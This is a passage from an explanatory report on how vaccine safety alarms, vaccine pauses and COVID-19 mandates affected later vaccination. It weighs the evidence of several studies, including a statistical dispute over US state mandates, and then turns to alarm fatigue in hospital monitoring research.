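The national surveys differ partly because they measured different things. A hospital can have a written policy and still not vaccinate every baby, which would explain why Clark's starting figure is so much lower. A hospital can also resume vaccinating without rewriting its policy, so the CDC's figures may exaggerate the loss. Clark's figures come from what nurses and managers told an interviewer about their own nursery, which may make them too favourable.

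The figures for groups D and E cover babies born from October to December 1999, when the new vaccine may still have been hard to get. The CDC expected supplies to be limited at first. Shortages are a less convincing explanation for the Oregon and Wisconsin figures, which come from the spring of 2000. So hospitals clearly failed to restore all of the lost protection promptly, but estimates of the unrestored share range from about a sixth to well over half.

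Inertia is a more likely explanation than doubts about mercury, because the new vaccine didn't contain thiomersal as a preservative. A hospital could stop vaccinating with one instruction to its nurses, and the alarm gave it an urgent reason to do so. Resuming required someone to notice the new advice, restore the standing orders and perhaps persuade doctors who had got used to giving the first dose at a later appointment. Vaccination could therefore stay suspended even if nobody involved thought that hepatitis B had become less dangerous.

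### Whether the delay spread

Postponing the first dose also left more children without all three doses by age two. In groups D and E, doctors typically moved the first dose to 5–6 months. Among children born in July 1999, the share who had not completed the course by that age was 6 percentage points higher than earlier trends predicted in group D and 9 points higher in group E. For children born that October, after the alarm had ended, the gaps were still 5 and 7 points.

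Lin and colleagues also studied three other providers. Groups A and B had rarely vaccinated at birth, so the statement hardly affected them, and their completion rates held steady or improved. Group C had vaccinated about half its babies at birth but typically delayed the first dose only until they were two months old or younger, and its completion rate improved too. This suggests that the damage came from a long delay rather than distrust of the vaccine. The comparison is imperfect, because group B had also started using a combined vaccine around that time. All the children had continuous insurance, so completion rates may have fallen further among poorer families.

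There is little sign that the alarm reduced uptake of other vaccines. In *Impact of Thimerosal-Related Changes in Hepatitis B Vaccine Birth-Dose Recommendations*, Luman, Fiore and colleagues (2004) studied 41,589 children across the country and found that hepatitis B coverage had fallen among 19-month-olds. Neither they nor Lin and colleagues found any consistent change for other childhood vaccines. If the alarm had made parents distrust vaccination in general, coverage for those vaccines should have fallen too.

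It is unclear how long the damage lasted. The CDC reported that 50.1% of babies born between January 2003 and June 2005 had the vaccine by the age of three days. Clark's figure of 47% before the alarm is a share of hospitals, not babies, so it can't serve as a baseline. In December 2005, the CDC's vaccine advisers firmly recommended vaccinating all newborns before they left hospital.

### The birth dose in 2026

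In December 2025 the same advisory committee, with new members, voted 8–3 to stop recommending the birth dose for every baby. If the mother had tested negative, parents would instead decide with a doctor whether to give it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Clinical Practice With The CDC Advisory Committee On Immunization Practices*. The CDC adopted the change, but a federal judge suspended it on 16 March 2026, as the plaintiffs announced in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

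The universal recommendation was therefore back in force while the case continued, Levin-Scherz (2026) reported that December in *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*. But about a third of newborns did not get the vaccine at birth in the first half of 2026. This may not be another failure to resume, because the ruling came almost eleven weeks into that period and the decline had started earlier. *Hepatitis B Virus*, a medical review, reports that newborn vaccination fell by more than 10% in the two years before the committee voted.

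The 2025 change also went further than the 1999 postponement. The Pulse of NH's *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* describes a computer model of babies born in 2026. In the model, delaying the first dose to two months for babies whose mothers had tested negative increased chronic infections by an estimated 19% over 20 years, compared with vaccinating all babies at birth. Leaving the decision to parents and doctors increased them by 83%.

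### A real risk and a short pause

The 2021 alarms differed from the thiomersal alarm because the danger was real. By 10 March 2021 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, had received 30 reports of blood clots among about 5 million people given the AstraZeneca vaccine. The EMA said this was no more than expected in the general population. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine anyway, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the EMA said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries resumed using it the following week.

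The total number of clots was misleading because the danger was a rare and serious combination of clots and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Twelve European countries later restricted the vaccine to older people, and Denmark and Norway never resumed using it. The countries that paused were therefore right that there was a danger, but they may still have overreacted. COVID-19 was spreading and was most dangerous to older people, for whom a week without the vaccine may have done more harm than good. The World Health Organization had advised countries to continue vaccinating while it reviewed the data.

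*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. It used difference-in-differences, which compares how much uptake changed in each group. For example, if vaccination rose by 20 points in the countries that paused and by 21 in the others, the estimated effect of pausing would be −1 point. The study also adjusted for how many doses each country received.

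None of the four estimates was statistically significant. The ranges below are rough 95% intervals worked out from the reported p-values.

| | Estimated effect of the pause, percentage points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Any COVID-19 vaccine, first dose | −0.52 | −6.3 to +5.3 |
| Any COVID-19 vaccine, both doses | −1.49 | −4.9 to +1.9 |
| AstraZeneca, first dose | +0.56 | −1.3 to +2.4 |
| AstraZeneca, both doses | −0.07 | −0.3 to +0.1 |

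These results rule out a collapse in vaccination but not a moderate fall. A fall of 5 percentage points would mean millions fewer vaccinated people across the EU. The AstraZeneca estimates look more precise, but few people in any of the countries received that vaccine, so even a change of one point could represent a large share of its users.

The comparison also measures the effect of the pause, not of the clots. People in the nine other countries heard the same news and knew that their neighbours had stopped, so the alarm may have put them off too. Jain and Lorgelly note that AstraZeneca uptake grew slowly in both groups. In a poll taken around the time of the suspensions, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier polls.

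People who doubted the AstraZeneca vaccine could have a different one, so their doubts did not have to reduce vaccination overall. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* describes a study by Deiana and colleagues (2022), which found that Italians switched towards the Pfizer vaccine after the suspension. The switch was larger in regions where people searched Google more for side effects. Denmark and Norway also moved to other vaccines. In 1999, newborns had no substitute vaccine until September.

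Resuming was also much simpler in 2021. A national authority suspended the vaccine and restarted it about a week later, during a closely watched campaign. In 1999 each hospital had to decide for itself to resume, more than two months after the alarm, when most people had stopped paying attention.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* attributes the pause to six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April. By then, the CDC's advisers had compared the clots they expected from the vaccine with the hospital admissions and deaths it could prevent, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*.

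Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed American internet users before, during and after the pause. They counted unvaccinated people as hesitant if they planned to delay or refuse vaccination. The hesitant share of unvaccinated respondents rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off.

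The hesitant share of unvaccinated respondents can rise even if no one changes their mind, because willing people leave the group as they get vaccinated. Multiplying the first two rows of the table below gives the hesitant share of all respondents, which avoids this problem.

| | Before the pause | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, share of all respondents | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| Hesitant, share of the unvaccinated | 62% | 67% | 66% |
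| Unvaccinated and hesitant, share of all respondents | 42% | 43% | 40% |

The pause seems to have made little difference to how many Americans were hesitant, but the survey questioned different people each day, only 5–7% of those invited took part, and there was no comparison group. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy was falling before the pause, rose during it, and then levelled off.

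Respondents' answers suggest a much bigger effect, including on other vaccines. After reading about the pause, 48.3% of unvaccinated people said it made them less willing to have the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43.1% said the same of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology. These answers probably overstate the effect on other vaccines, because about two-thirds of unvaccinated people were already hesitant, and someone who never intended to have any vaccine can easily say that bad news has made them less willing.

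### Whether a visible pause builds trust

Regulators who pause a vaccine often argue that the pause shows the safety system works. If an agency stops a vaccine over six cases of blood clots in a whole country, people can see that somebody is checking, and they have more reason to trust the vaccine when it returns. People might have concluded that the agency was hiding something if it had carried on and the clots had come to light later.

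The American survey partly supports this. After reading about the pause, 33.9% of respondents said it increased their trust in vaccine safety monitoring and 40.1% said it made no difference, which leaves about a quarter whose trust fell. The response depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC. Among those who did, 46.6% gained trust in the monitoring and 13.3% lost it, compared with 19.1% and 51.6% among those who didn't. Of those who didn't trust the CDC, 63.8% also said the pause had put them off the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, compared with 22.4% of those who did.

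So a pause mostly reassures people who needed little reassurance. It may still be better than concealing the clots, but neither study can test that, because neither includes a country where the regulator knew about them and kept quiet. Even in the European countries that kept vaccinating, the investigation was public, so residents could see the safety system working.

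## COVID-19 vaccine mandates and later vaccination

COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, so it was not a false alarm. People have since argued about the measures against it, especially the mandates of 2021, when many governments and employers required vaccination for work, study or travel. Critics say the mandates demanded more than the danger justified. Some also say that people who were compelled to have one vaccine later refused others they would once have accepted.

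Officials had some reason to think that persuasion was losing its effect. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) reports that Americans were getting 3.38 million doses a day at the peak in mid-April 2021 but fewer than a million by the end of June, when a third of adults still hadn't had a dose. But losing a job is a heavy penalty, and a mandate that barely raised vaccination would be hard to defend. Whether a mandate was justified is a separate question from how it affected later vaccination, because people can resent a justified order or be untroubled by an unjustified one.

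### How compulsion could affect a voluntary vaccine

Reactance, the urge to resist a demand because it restricts one's freedom, can also make people resist things that nobody demanded. For example, a nurse whose hospital requires the COVID-19 vaccine might get it only to keep her job, then assert her freedom by turning down the flu vaccine, which is optional. If many people do this, flu vaccination should fall mainly among those who opposed the mandate, including some who used to get the flu vaccine every winter.

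Vaccination can also fall simply because a mandate has ended. Someone who had the COVID-19 vaccine only because an employer required it will probably skip the booster once the requirement is lifted. That person may not resent the mandate, and would have skipped the booster without it too. In this case, the mandate raised vaccination temporarily. To show a harmful spillover, researchers have to find that voluntary vaccination fell below the level it would have reached without the mandate.

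Mandating one vaccine could also increase voluntary uptake of others. Neufeind, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues (2022), in *How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities*, point out that a parent who has to take a child to the doctor for one vaccine can easily accept another on the same visit. Experience of vaccination may help too, since Maurer and Harris found that Americans who had had the seasonal flu vaccine were more willing to have the pandemic one in 2009.

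### Experiments on anger about mandates

The first experiment on this kind of spillover came years before COVID-19. *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination* (Betsch and Böhm, 2016) tested whether making one vaccine compulsory changed the uptake of another that stayed voluntary. In an online game, 297 people made two simulated vaccination decisions in a row, with real rewards that depended on their choices. Compulsion angered players who already had a rather negative attitude to vaccination, and they then chose the voluntary vaccine less often.

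The later experiments measured only intentions. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues report a total sample of 4,629, but most of those people only answered survey questions about mandates. The two experiments had 993 and 579 participants.

In the larger study, in June 2020, Germans imagined that a future COVID-19 vaccine would be either compulsory or voluntary. They then used seven-point scales to rate how frustrated, annoyed, disturbed and restricted they felt (their reactance) and how likely they were to get a flu vaccine. Reactance averaged 3.44 with a compulsory vaccine and 2.54 with a voluntary one. For each additional point of reactance, the intention to get a flu vaccine was about 0.20 points lower.

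The effect depended heavily on what people thought of mandates beforehand. Among people with a fairly negative view, the mandate raised reactance by 4.29 points if nobody explained why high vaccination rates matter. Multiplying that by the 0.20 gives an estimated fall of about 0.85 points in the intention to have a flu vaccine. An explanation reduced the estimated fall modestly, to 0.70 points. People who liked mandates were more annoyed when vaccination was voluntary, so for them the estimated effect of a mandate on that intention was positive, at 0.29 points without an explanation and 0.42 with one.

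These effects roughly cancel. The mandate raised average reactance by 0.94 points, which implies a fall of about 0.19 in flu-vaccine intentions. Its estimated effect through other routes was a rise of 0.20 in those intentions, though this was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore suggests that a mandate would polarise people over the flu vaccine rather than reduce flu vaccination overall.

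Even the polarisation may be exaggerated, because the estimate of 0.20 comes from a regression that did not adjust for people's earlier attitudes to vaccines. The researchers randomised only the policy, not people's anger about it. People who are furious about a vaccine mandate probably disliked vaccines already, and would have been less keen on the flu vaccine whatever the policy was.

In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) asked 1,394 Americans to imagine that the COVID-19 vaccine was freely available, compulsory, or so scarce that they would have to wait for it. Both restrictions made some people angry. Angrier people were less willing to have an unrelated chickenpox vaccine if they had imagined a compulsory COVID-19 vaccine, but more willing if they had imagined a scarce one.

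Sprengholz and his colleagues interpret both results as people trying to regain a lost freedom. But most people who are angry about a vaccine shortage want vaccines, and most who are angry about a mandate don't, so the two groups would differ in their willingness to have a chickenpox vaccine even if anger had no effect. The researchers describe the effects on chickenpox vaccination as "rather small".

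A better test is whether people in the compulsory condition were less willing overall, because they were assigned to it at random. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, 2023), a research review, lists this comparison for what appear to be the same experiments. It reports no net effect on flu vaccination in Germany and a 9.4% increase in willingness to have the chickenpox vaccine in the United States. It also lists one German experiment, about compulsory COVID-19 vaccination for children, in which willingness to have a chickenpox vaccine fell.

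The second experiment in *Vaccination policy reactance* can't be used to compare people who imagined a mandate with people who didn't, because all 579 American participants imagined one, either for every adult or only for health workers. Some were angry even when the mandate did not apply to them. On a seven-point scale, predicted intention to get a flu vaccine was 5.3 among the least angry people and 2.2 among the most angry. The difference was much smaller for wearing a mask in shops, at 7.0 and 6.3. Even the angriest people said they would nearly always wear a mask, which suggests that they objected mostly to vaccines and not to precautions in general.

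| Study | Participants | Voluntary vaccine | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betsch and Böhm | 297 online | Second vaccine in a game | Choices with money at stake |
| Sprengholz and colleagues, June 2020 | 993 Germans | Flu | Intentions |
| Sprengholz and colleagues, November 2020 | 579 Americans | Flu | Intentions |
| Sprengholz and colleagues, January 2021 | 1,394 Americans | Chickenpox | Intentions |
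| Neufeind and colleagues | 4,863 German parents | Other childhood vaccines | Parents' reports of vaccinations, and intentions |

Opposition to mandatory COVID-19 vaccination was also growing before anyone had experienced it. In the German surveys, support fell from about 73% in April 2020, during the lockdown, to 41% at the end of October, when no vaccine was available yet. Support kept falling in the autumn as infections rose past their earlier peak, so people weren't simply responding to a smaller danger. British scepticism about swine flu in 2009 was similarly common before anyone in the country had died. If people already disliked mandates in 2020, their dislike of vaccines in 2022 isn't necessarily a result of the mandates of 2021.

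### German parents and the measles mandate

From March 2020, Germany required children to have proof of measles immunity to attend kindergarten or school, while all other childhood vaccines stayed voluntary. Parents who didn't comply could lose their child's kindergarten place or be fined up to €2,500. Neufeind and colleagues surveyed 4,863 parents in August and September 2020. About 74% agreed with the mandate for children, and 14% were angry or frustrated about it.

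Angrier parents were less likely to have given their babies other vaccines. Each extra point of reactance on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds that a baby had received the six-in-one vaccine, which protects against diseases such as diphtheria, tetanus and polio. The regression implies that about 93% of the calmest parents' babies had received it, compared with about 44% of the angriest parents' babies.

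That gap is very large, but much of it surely existed before the mandate. A parent who distrusts vaccines will skip the six-in-one vaccine and also resent a measles mandate. When Neufeind and colleagues adjusted for confidence in vaccines and four other attitudes, each point of reactance multiplied the odds by 0.73 instead of 0.50. The adjustment removed about half of the association, and five short survey questions probably didn't capture everything that matters. Some of the older babies would also have been due for their first doses before the mandate began, so the mandate can't have caused those refusals unless the parents were reacting to it in advance.

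People with more reactance also had weaker intentions to get later vaccines. For the booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, intention was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale for each additional point of reactance, or 0.25 points lower after adjusting for the other attitudes. For the human papillomavirus vaccine, it was 0.36 points lower, or 0.16 after the same adjustment.

Neufeind and colleagues report that official figures for 2020 showed no fall in infant vaccination against diphtheria or meningococcal disease. These figures are better evidence than the survey on whether the mandate reduced vaccination overall, but one year of data can't settle the question, especially the first year of a pandemic. Other parents may have accepted more vaccines during the compulsory visit, hiding refusals by angry parents. Still, if the mandate had caused most of the gap between calm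 and angry parents, the national figures should have shown a clear fall, because 14% of parents were angry and even a 20-point fall among their babies would lower the national figure by nearly 3 points.

### The dispute over American states

The best-known claim of real-world harm comes from a US study by Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024), which compared 19 states that had mandated COVID-19 vaccination for some groups, such as state employees, with 22 states that had banned such requirements. They reported that people in mandate states were less likely to get COVID-19 boosters between November 2021 and May 2022, and that adults and children there were less likely to get flu vaccines in the 2021–22 season. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say* reports that the gap was larger among states where fewer people had received the COVID-19 vaccine.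 Rains and Richards concluded that mandates can reduce uptake of other, voluntary vaccines.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran the analysis with their data and code and made one change. Rains and Richards had controlled for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate. Fitzgerald took that control out, and every result changed sign:

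| Difference between mandate states and ban states | COVID-19 boosters | Adult flu vaccine | Child flu vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 vaccination rate as a control | −0.072 | −0.119 | −0.179 |
| Without it | +0.045 | +0.058 | +0.079 |

A negative number means lower uptake in mandate states, and all six numbers are statistically significant. Uptake was higher in mandate states than in ban states overall, but lower than in ban states with the same COVID-19 vaccination rate.

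States where people like vaccines will have more booster and flu vaccinations, so a fair comparison should allow for how people felt about vaccines. Rains and Richards controlled for the COVID-19 vaccination rate partly for that reason, but this is a problem because a mandate may change that rate too.

Suppose that a mandate raises COVID-19 vaccination by 5 percentage points and has no effect on flu vaccination. A state with the mandate and a state that bans mandates both end up with 65% of people vaccinated against COVID-19. Without its mandate, the first state would have reached only 60%, so its residents are less willing to be vaccinated than people in the second state, and fewer of them will get flu vaccines. An analyst who compares the two states because their COVID-19 rates match will wrongly conclude that the mandate reduced flu vaccination.

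This is collider bias. A collider is something that two other things both influence. Here, the mandate and people's willingness both influence the COVID-19 vaccination rate, so comparing only places with the same rate creates a link between the mandate and willingness. Fitzgerald gives a famous example in which smoking during pregnancy seemed to protect babies once researchers controlled for birth weight. Smoking makes babies smaller, but so do more dangerous conditions. A small baby whose mother didn't smoke is therefore more likely to have one of those conditions, so among small babies, those whose mothers smoked can look healthier.

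This bias would disappear if mandates had no effect on COVID-19 vaccination. Rains and Richards found no significant effect in the two months after states introduced mandates, but they acknowledged that they had too little data to detect a small one. Fitzgerald cites research that found strong positive effects, including in New York City.

Partisanship could produce the negative numbers even if the mandates had no effect. The states that banned vaccine requirements were mostly conservative, and Americans split by party over COVID-19 vaccines. If conservatives were much more reluctant to get a COVID-19 vaccine but only slightly more reluctant to get a flu vaccine, a conservative state would have a higher flu vaccination rate than a liberal state with the same COVID-19 vaccination rate. The conservative state's COVID-19 vaccination rate would understate how willing its people are to get other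 vaccines. This would explain the flu results better than the booster results, since the booster was also a COVID-19 vaccine.

The link between COVID-19 and flu vaccination is also suspiciously strong. If the rates run from 0 to 1, the published coefficients imply that 10 more points of COVID-19 vaccination went with 15 more points of flu vaccination among adults and 22 more among children. Differences between states are unlikely to be that steep. The models appear to use repeated readings of the same 41 states, 25 each for boosters and for children's flu vaccines, so much of the slope may come from both kinds of vaccination accumulating over the winter. Applying that slope to the gap between mandate and ban states would predict implausibly high flu vaccination in the mandate states, making their actual rates look low.

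Fitzgerald acknowledges that his version doesn't show that mandates helped either. Vaccination was already more popular in states that adopted mandates than in states that banned them, so mandate states should have more boosters and flu vaccines even if their mandates did some harm. Removing the control reverses the sign of the result and eliminates the collider bias, but it doesn't account for this difference.

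In their reply, Rains and Richards added controls for attitudes to vaccine requirements in January 2021 and for flu vaccination in 2018–19. Both measures predate the mandates, so the mandates can't have affected them. But Rains and Richards also kept the COVID-19 vaccination rate in the models, arguing that reactance depends on how people already feel about the behaviour. All the differences stayed negative, and nearly all were statistically significant.

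In *Response to "Reply to Fitzgerald"* (Fitzgerald, 2024), the signs of the estimates change again. Rains and Richards had not published the code for their reply, so Fitzgerald rebuilt their new models as best he could and got very similar, though not identical, results. When he dropped the COVID-19 vaccination rate and kept the new controls, the estimates ranged from +0.045 to +0.080. He is right that the earlier measures make it hard to justify controlling for the COVID-19 rate. They already capture what people felt beforehand, and other influences on uptake of all the vaccines, such as access to healthcare, could still bias a comparison that includes that rate.

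Fitzgerald calls this strong evidence that collider bias produced the original finding. It is good evidence that the finding depends on one questionable choice, but the new controls did little to most of the positive estimates. Controlling for flu vaccination in 2018–19 cut the estimate for children's flu vaccines from +0.079 to +0.063 with the adult rate, or +0.055 with the child rate. The estimates for boosters and adult flu vaccines hardly moved. Adding the 2021 attitudes barely changed any of the three, and the booster estimate went from +0.045 to +0.046. Either attitudes hardly differed between the two groups of states, which is hard to believe, or the survey measured them too crudely to correct for the difference. The positive estimates probably still mostly reflect which states chose to have mandates.

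Comparing states across the country has another weakness that statistical controls can't fix. People in states that banned mandates still heard about mandates in other states, and some federal mandates applied nationwide. If people can resent a mandate that doesn't cover them, as the American experiment suggests, then the states with bans were exposed too. The comparison of European countries during the AstraZeneca suspension had the same problem.

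### What happened when states banned requirements

If fear of compulsion discourages people from getting vaccinated, a law that forbids compulsion might encourage them. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) examines laws of this kind. Between March and September 2021, 21 of the 48 contiguous US states banned at least some organisations from requiring proof of COVID-19 vaccination. Brosi and colleagues compared counties in those states with counties across the border, up to 150 miles away, and measured how the weekly number of first doses among people under 65 changed after the ban.

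Overall, the bans on vaccine mandates had no significant effect. But in the ten states where the governor issued the ban by executive order, weekly first doses rose by 38–44% more than in the neighbouring counties over the next eight weeks. There was no significant change in the eleven states where the legislature passed the ban. The increase was concentrated in counties with more Trump voters and more vaccine hesitancy. Brosi and colleagues interpret the increase as reactance fading once people felt free to choose.

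Comparing neighbouring counties is clever, and better than comparing Vermont with Alabama. But treating the executive-order result as the effect of bans in general would be a serious mistake, because the bans as a group showed no effect. A governor's order may sound more emphatic than a bill, but it can also take effect sooner, and timing mattered a great deal in 2021. States opened vaccination to all adults on different dates that spring, and Brosi and colleagues do not list eligibility dates among their main adjustments. If a governor banned requirements in about the same week that younger adults became eligible, first doses would have surged even without the ban.

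Even if the explanation is right, it concerns a person's first COVID-19 vaccine. It suggests that the threat of a mandate can deter some people, which makes a spillover to other vaccines more plausible. However, Brosi and colleagues did not study any other vaccine.

### Whether mandates raised vaccination

In *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung found little evidence that mandates reduced the number of people who got the required vaccine. Many of the studies they reviewed were about certificates, which people had to show to enter places such as restaurants, gyms and concerts. A certificate is milder than a mandate because people can refuse the vaccine if they are willing to stay away from those places.

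The table gives their figures from two sets of estimates, the first of daily doses and the second of people who had received at least one dose. The figures are relative increases, so a rise from 50 to 60 doses is shown as 20%.

| Country | Daily doses | People with at least one dose |
|---|---|---|
| France | +41% | +24% |
| Switzerland | +27% | – |
| Israel | +25% | – |
| Italy | +14% | +6% |
| Germany | +11%, no clear effect | +10% |
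| Denmark | +11%, no clear effect | – |

These studies did not assign certificates at random, but they compared actual vaccination with an estimate of what would have happened without them, which makes them more persuasive than experiments about imaginary policies. The estimates vary a lot even for the same country, partly because they measure different things. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung note that policies generally had less effect where vaccination was already high, and that the policies had little effect on people who strongly opposed vaccination.

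*State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* reports that state mandates for American health workers were associated with a rise of about 3 to 6 percentage points in the share vaccinated, from a starting level of 84–88%. That rise equals between a fifth and a half of the workers who were still unvaccinated. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of 45 studies, describes a similar result in nursing homes, where staff vaccination rose by 5.4 points under strict mandates and by 2.2 points where staff could have regular tests instead.

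This doesn't really conflict with Rains and Richards' finding that state mandates made no detectable difference to vaccination, because their figures cover everyone in a state and the mandates covered only certain groups. If a mandate applies to 5% of a state's residents and raises vaccination among them by 6 points, the state's overall rate rises by 0.3 points, which is too little to detect in the weekly figures. A mandate that small is also unlikely to cause a large statewide fall in flu vaccination, unless it angered many people it didn't cover.

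In the experiments reported in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, Americans were more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine if they needed it for work, school or travel. People who dislike being told what to do responded at least as well as others. In one experiment, though, they felt less morally obliged to have the vaccine when it was compulsory. This suggests that compulsion can get people vaccinated while weakening their motive to come back voluntarily.

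None of these results on first doses can rule out more refusals later. For example, *Association Between State-Issued COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Vaccine Administration Rates* covers only the eight weeks after each announcement. A count that stops then will include the whole benefit of a mandate but miss any refusals the following winter.

### After the requirement ended

Western Australia is the most suggestive case that a mandate may reduce later vaccination. The state required many workers to have a third dose of the COVID-19 vaccine, and it had the highest third-dose coverage in Australia. It lifted the mandate for most industries in June 2022 and never required a fourth dose. Its fourth-dose coverage was then among the lowest in the country, according to *‘COVID Is Coming, and I’m Bloody Scared’*, an interview study of adults with health conditions that put them at higher risk.

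Half of the hesitant people in that study got vaccinated because of the mandate, without changing their minds about the vaccine or the disease. One of them, called Charlie, was angry about the mandate, and he and another man made clear they would take no more doses than the state required. Compulsion can leave people as sceptical as they were before, and that scepticism is enough to explain why the two men stopped.

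If the mandate had merely brought in reluctant people who later dropped out, fourth-dose coverage should have fallen back to roughly the level of other states. Instead, the state fell to near the bottom, which suggests that something also put off people who might otherwise have volunteered. Resentment is one possibility. But according to the interview study, Australians in different states had also been through different outbreaks in 2022, and people's ideas about how to become immune were changing. Someone who has just recovered from COVID-19 may reasonably feel less need for another dose. The case is a good reason to look for a backlash, but it is poor evidence that one occurred, because it involves only one state, which differed from the others in many ways.

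The same difficulty applies to the wider decline in enthusiasm for COVID-19 vaccines. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung report that by October 2022, 68% of Americans had completed the original course but only 34% had had an additional dose, so half of those who completed the course had not come back. Most American mandates covered only the original course, so some of these people may have stopped because nobody made them continue. Others had been infected, disliked the side effects, or thought the danger had passed. A fall this large must have had causes besides mandates, because most Americans never faced a mandate from their state.

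Childhood vaccination is even harder to link to the mandates, because officials have also changed their advice. Hepatitis B vaccination of American newborns began falling before the CDC's advisers voted to change the recommendation in December 2025, so the new advice can't have started the decline, although public argument about the vaccine may have. After the vote, official advice, court rulings and parents' attitudes were all changing at once. To attribute the low figures of 2026 to the COVID-19 mandates, researchers would have to separate the mandates' effect from the effects of these other changes.

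Political loyalty could also spread distrust from one vaccine to another. A parent who hears trusted politicians attack COVID-19 vaccines may start to doubt childhood vaccines, even if nobody in the family faced a mandate. If mandates were the cause, voluntary vaccination should have fallen further among people whose employers required the COVID-19 vaccine than among similar people, with similar politics, whose employers didn't. Vaccination records linked to employment records could test this over several winters. State averages can't separate the two explanations, because the states most opposed to mandates often banned them.

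## Frequent alarms in hospitals, air traffic control and AI tools

A hospital nurse can hear more alarms in one shift than a resident of tornado country hears in years. Most of the hospital alarms need no action, which is why hospitals worry about alarm fatigue. Responses to workplace alarms are also easier to study than responses to pandemics, because machines log every alarm and a camera or computer can record what people did next. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on what people remember or say they would do.

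### Compliance and reliance

The scores in the road-salting experiment combined compliance with reliance, but people can do one without the other. Residents of the example town comply with the storm siren if they go to the cellar when it sounds, and rely on it if they sleep through nights when it is silent without getting up to check the sky.

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed events should mainly reduce reliance. Over 10,000 days the siren sounded 585 times, and 15% of those warnings came true. If the false alarms doubled, only 8% of warnings would come true, but the chance of a storm on a silent day would stay at about 0.1%. A sensible resident would respond less readily to the siren but trust its silence as much as before. If the misses doubled instead, the chance of a storm on a silent day would rise to 0.2%, while 14% of warnings would still come true.

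Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance and reliance are separate. They had 32 students follow a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge and pressing a key if its reading left a permitted range. They made the gauge hard to read and changed the range every 30 seconds, so checking it took mental effort.

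One group had no alarm, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

After a true alarm, students with the perfect alarm pressed the key in 0.41 seconds on average, and students whose alarm missed failures took 0.37 seconds. Students who got false alarms took 1.69 seconds. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials, so the false alarms made responses slower than having no alarm.

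These students rarely ignored the alarm. They reported a failure after 93% of true alarms, but they apparently checked the gauge before responding. Their checks weren't very accurate, since they also reported a failure after about a third of the false alarms.

As expected, misses reduced students' reliance on the alarm but not their compliance with it. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of those failures, but they followed the target less accurately.

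False alarms also reduced reliance, which the simple theory doesn't predict. Dixon and colleagues measured how far students strayed from the target in the seconds before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 for students with false alarms, 182 for students with misses, and 98 and 131 in the other two groups, though the difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so those students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they evidently kept checking it.

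Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people decide the whole system is unreliable, or that the constant interruptions disrupted the joystick task. They also consider a third explanation, that students looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, but doubt it because those students responded more slowly. This explanation deserves more weight than they give it, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Anyone that sure an alarm is coming will start glancing at the gauge. Few real alarms are so predictable, so people may not lose reliance on them in the same way.

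Each group had only seven or eight students, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. But the slow response to true alarms is a large effect, and it suggests what alarm fatigue may look like outside the laboratory. People who have had many false alarms may still respond, but later, because they check first.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributor to serious hospital accidents involving alarms. Hardly anyone had then measured it in a hospital. Two years later Bonafide, Lin and colleagues published *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, a study that used cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital.

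Researchers filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care and 99% of those on the general ward needed no action. The researchers left one child out of the analysis because the child's monitor sounded 1,430 times in five hours, or nearly five times a minute.

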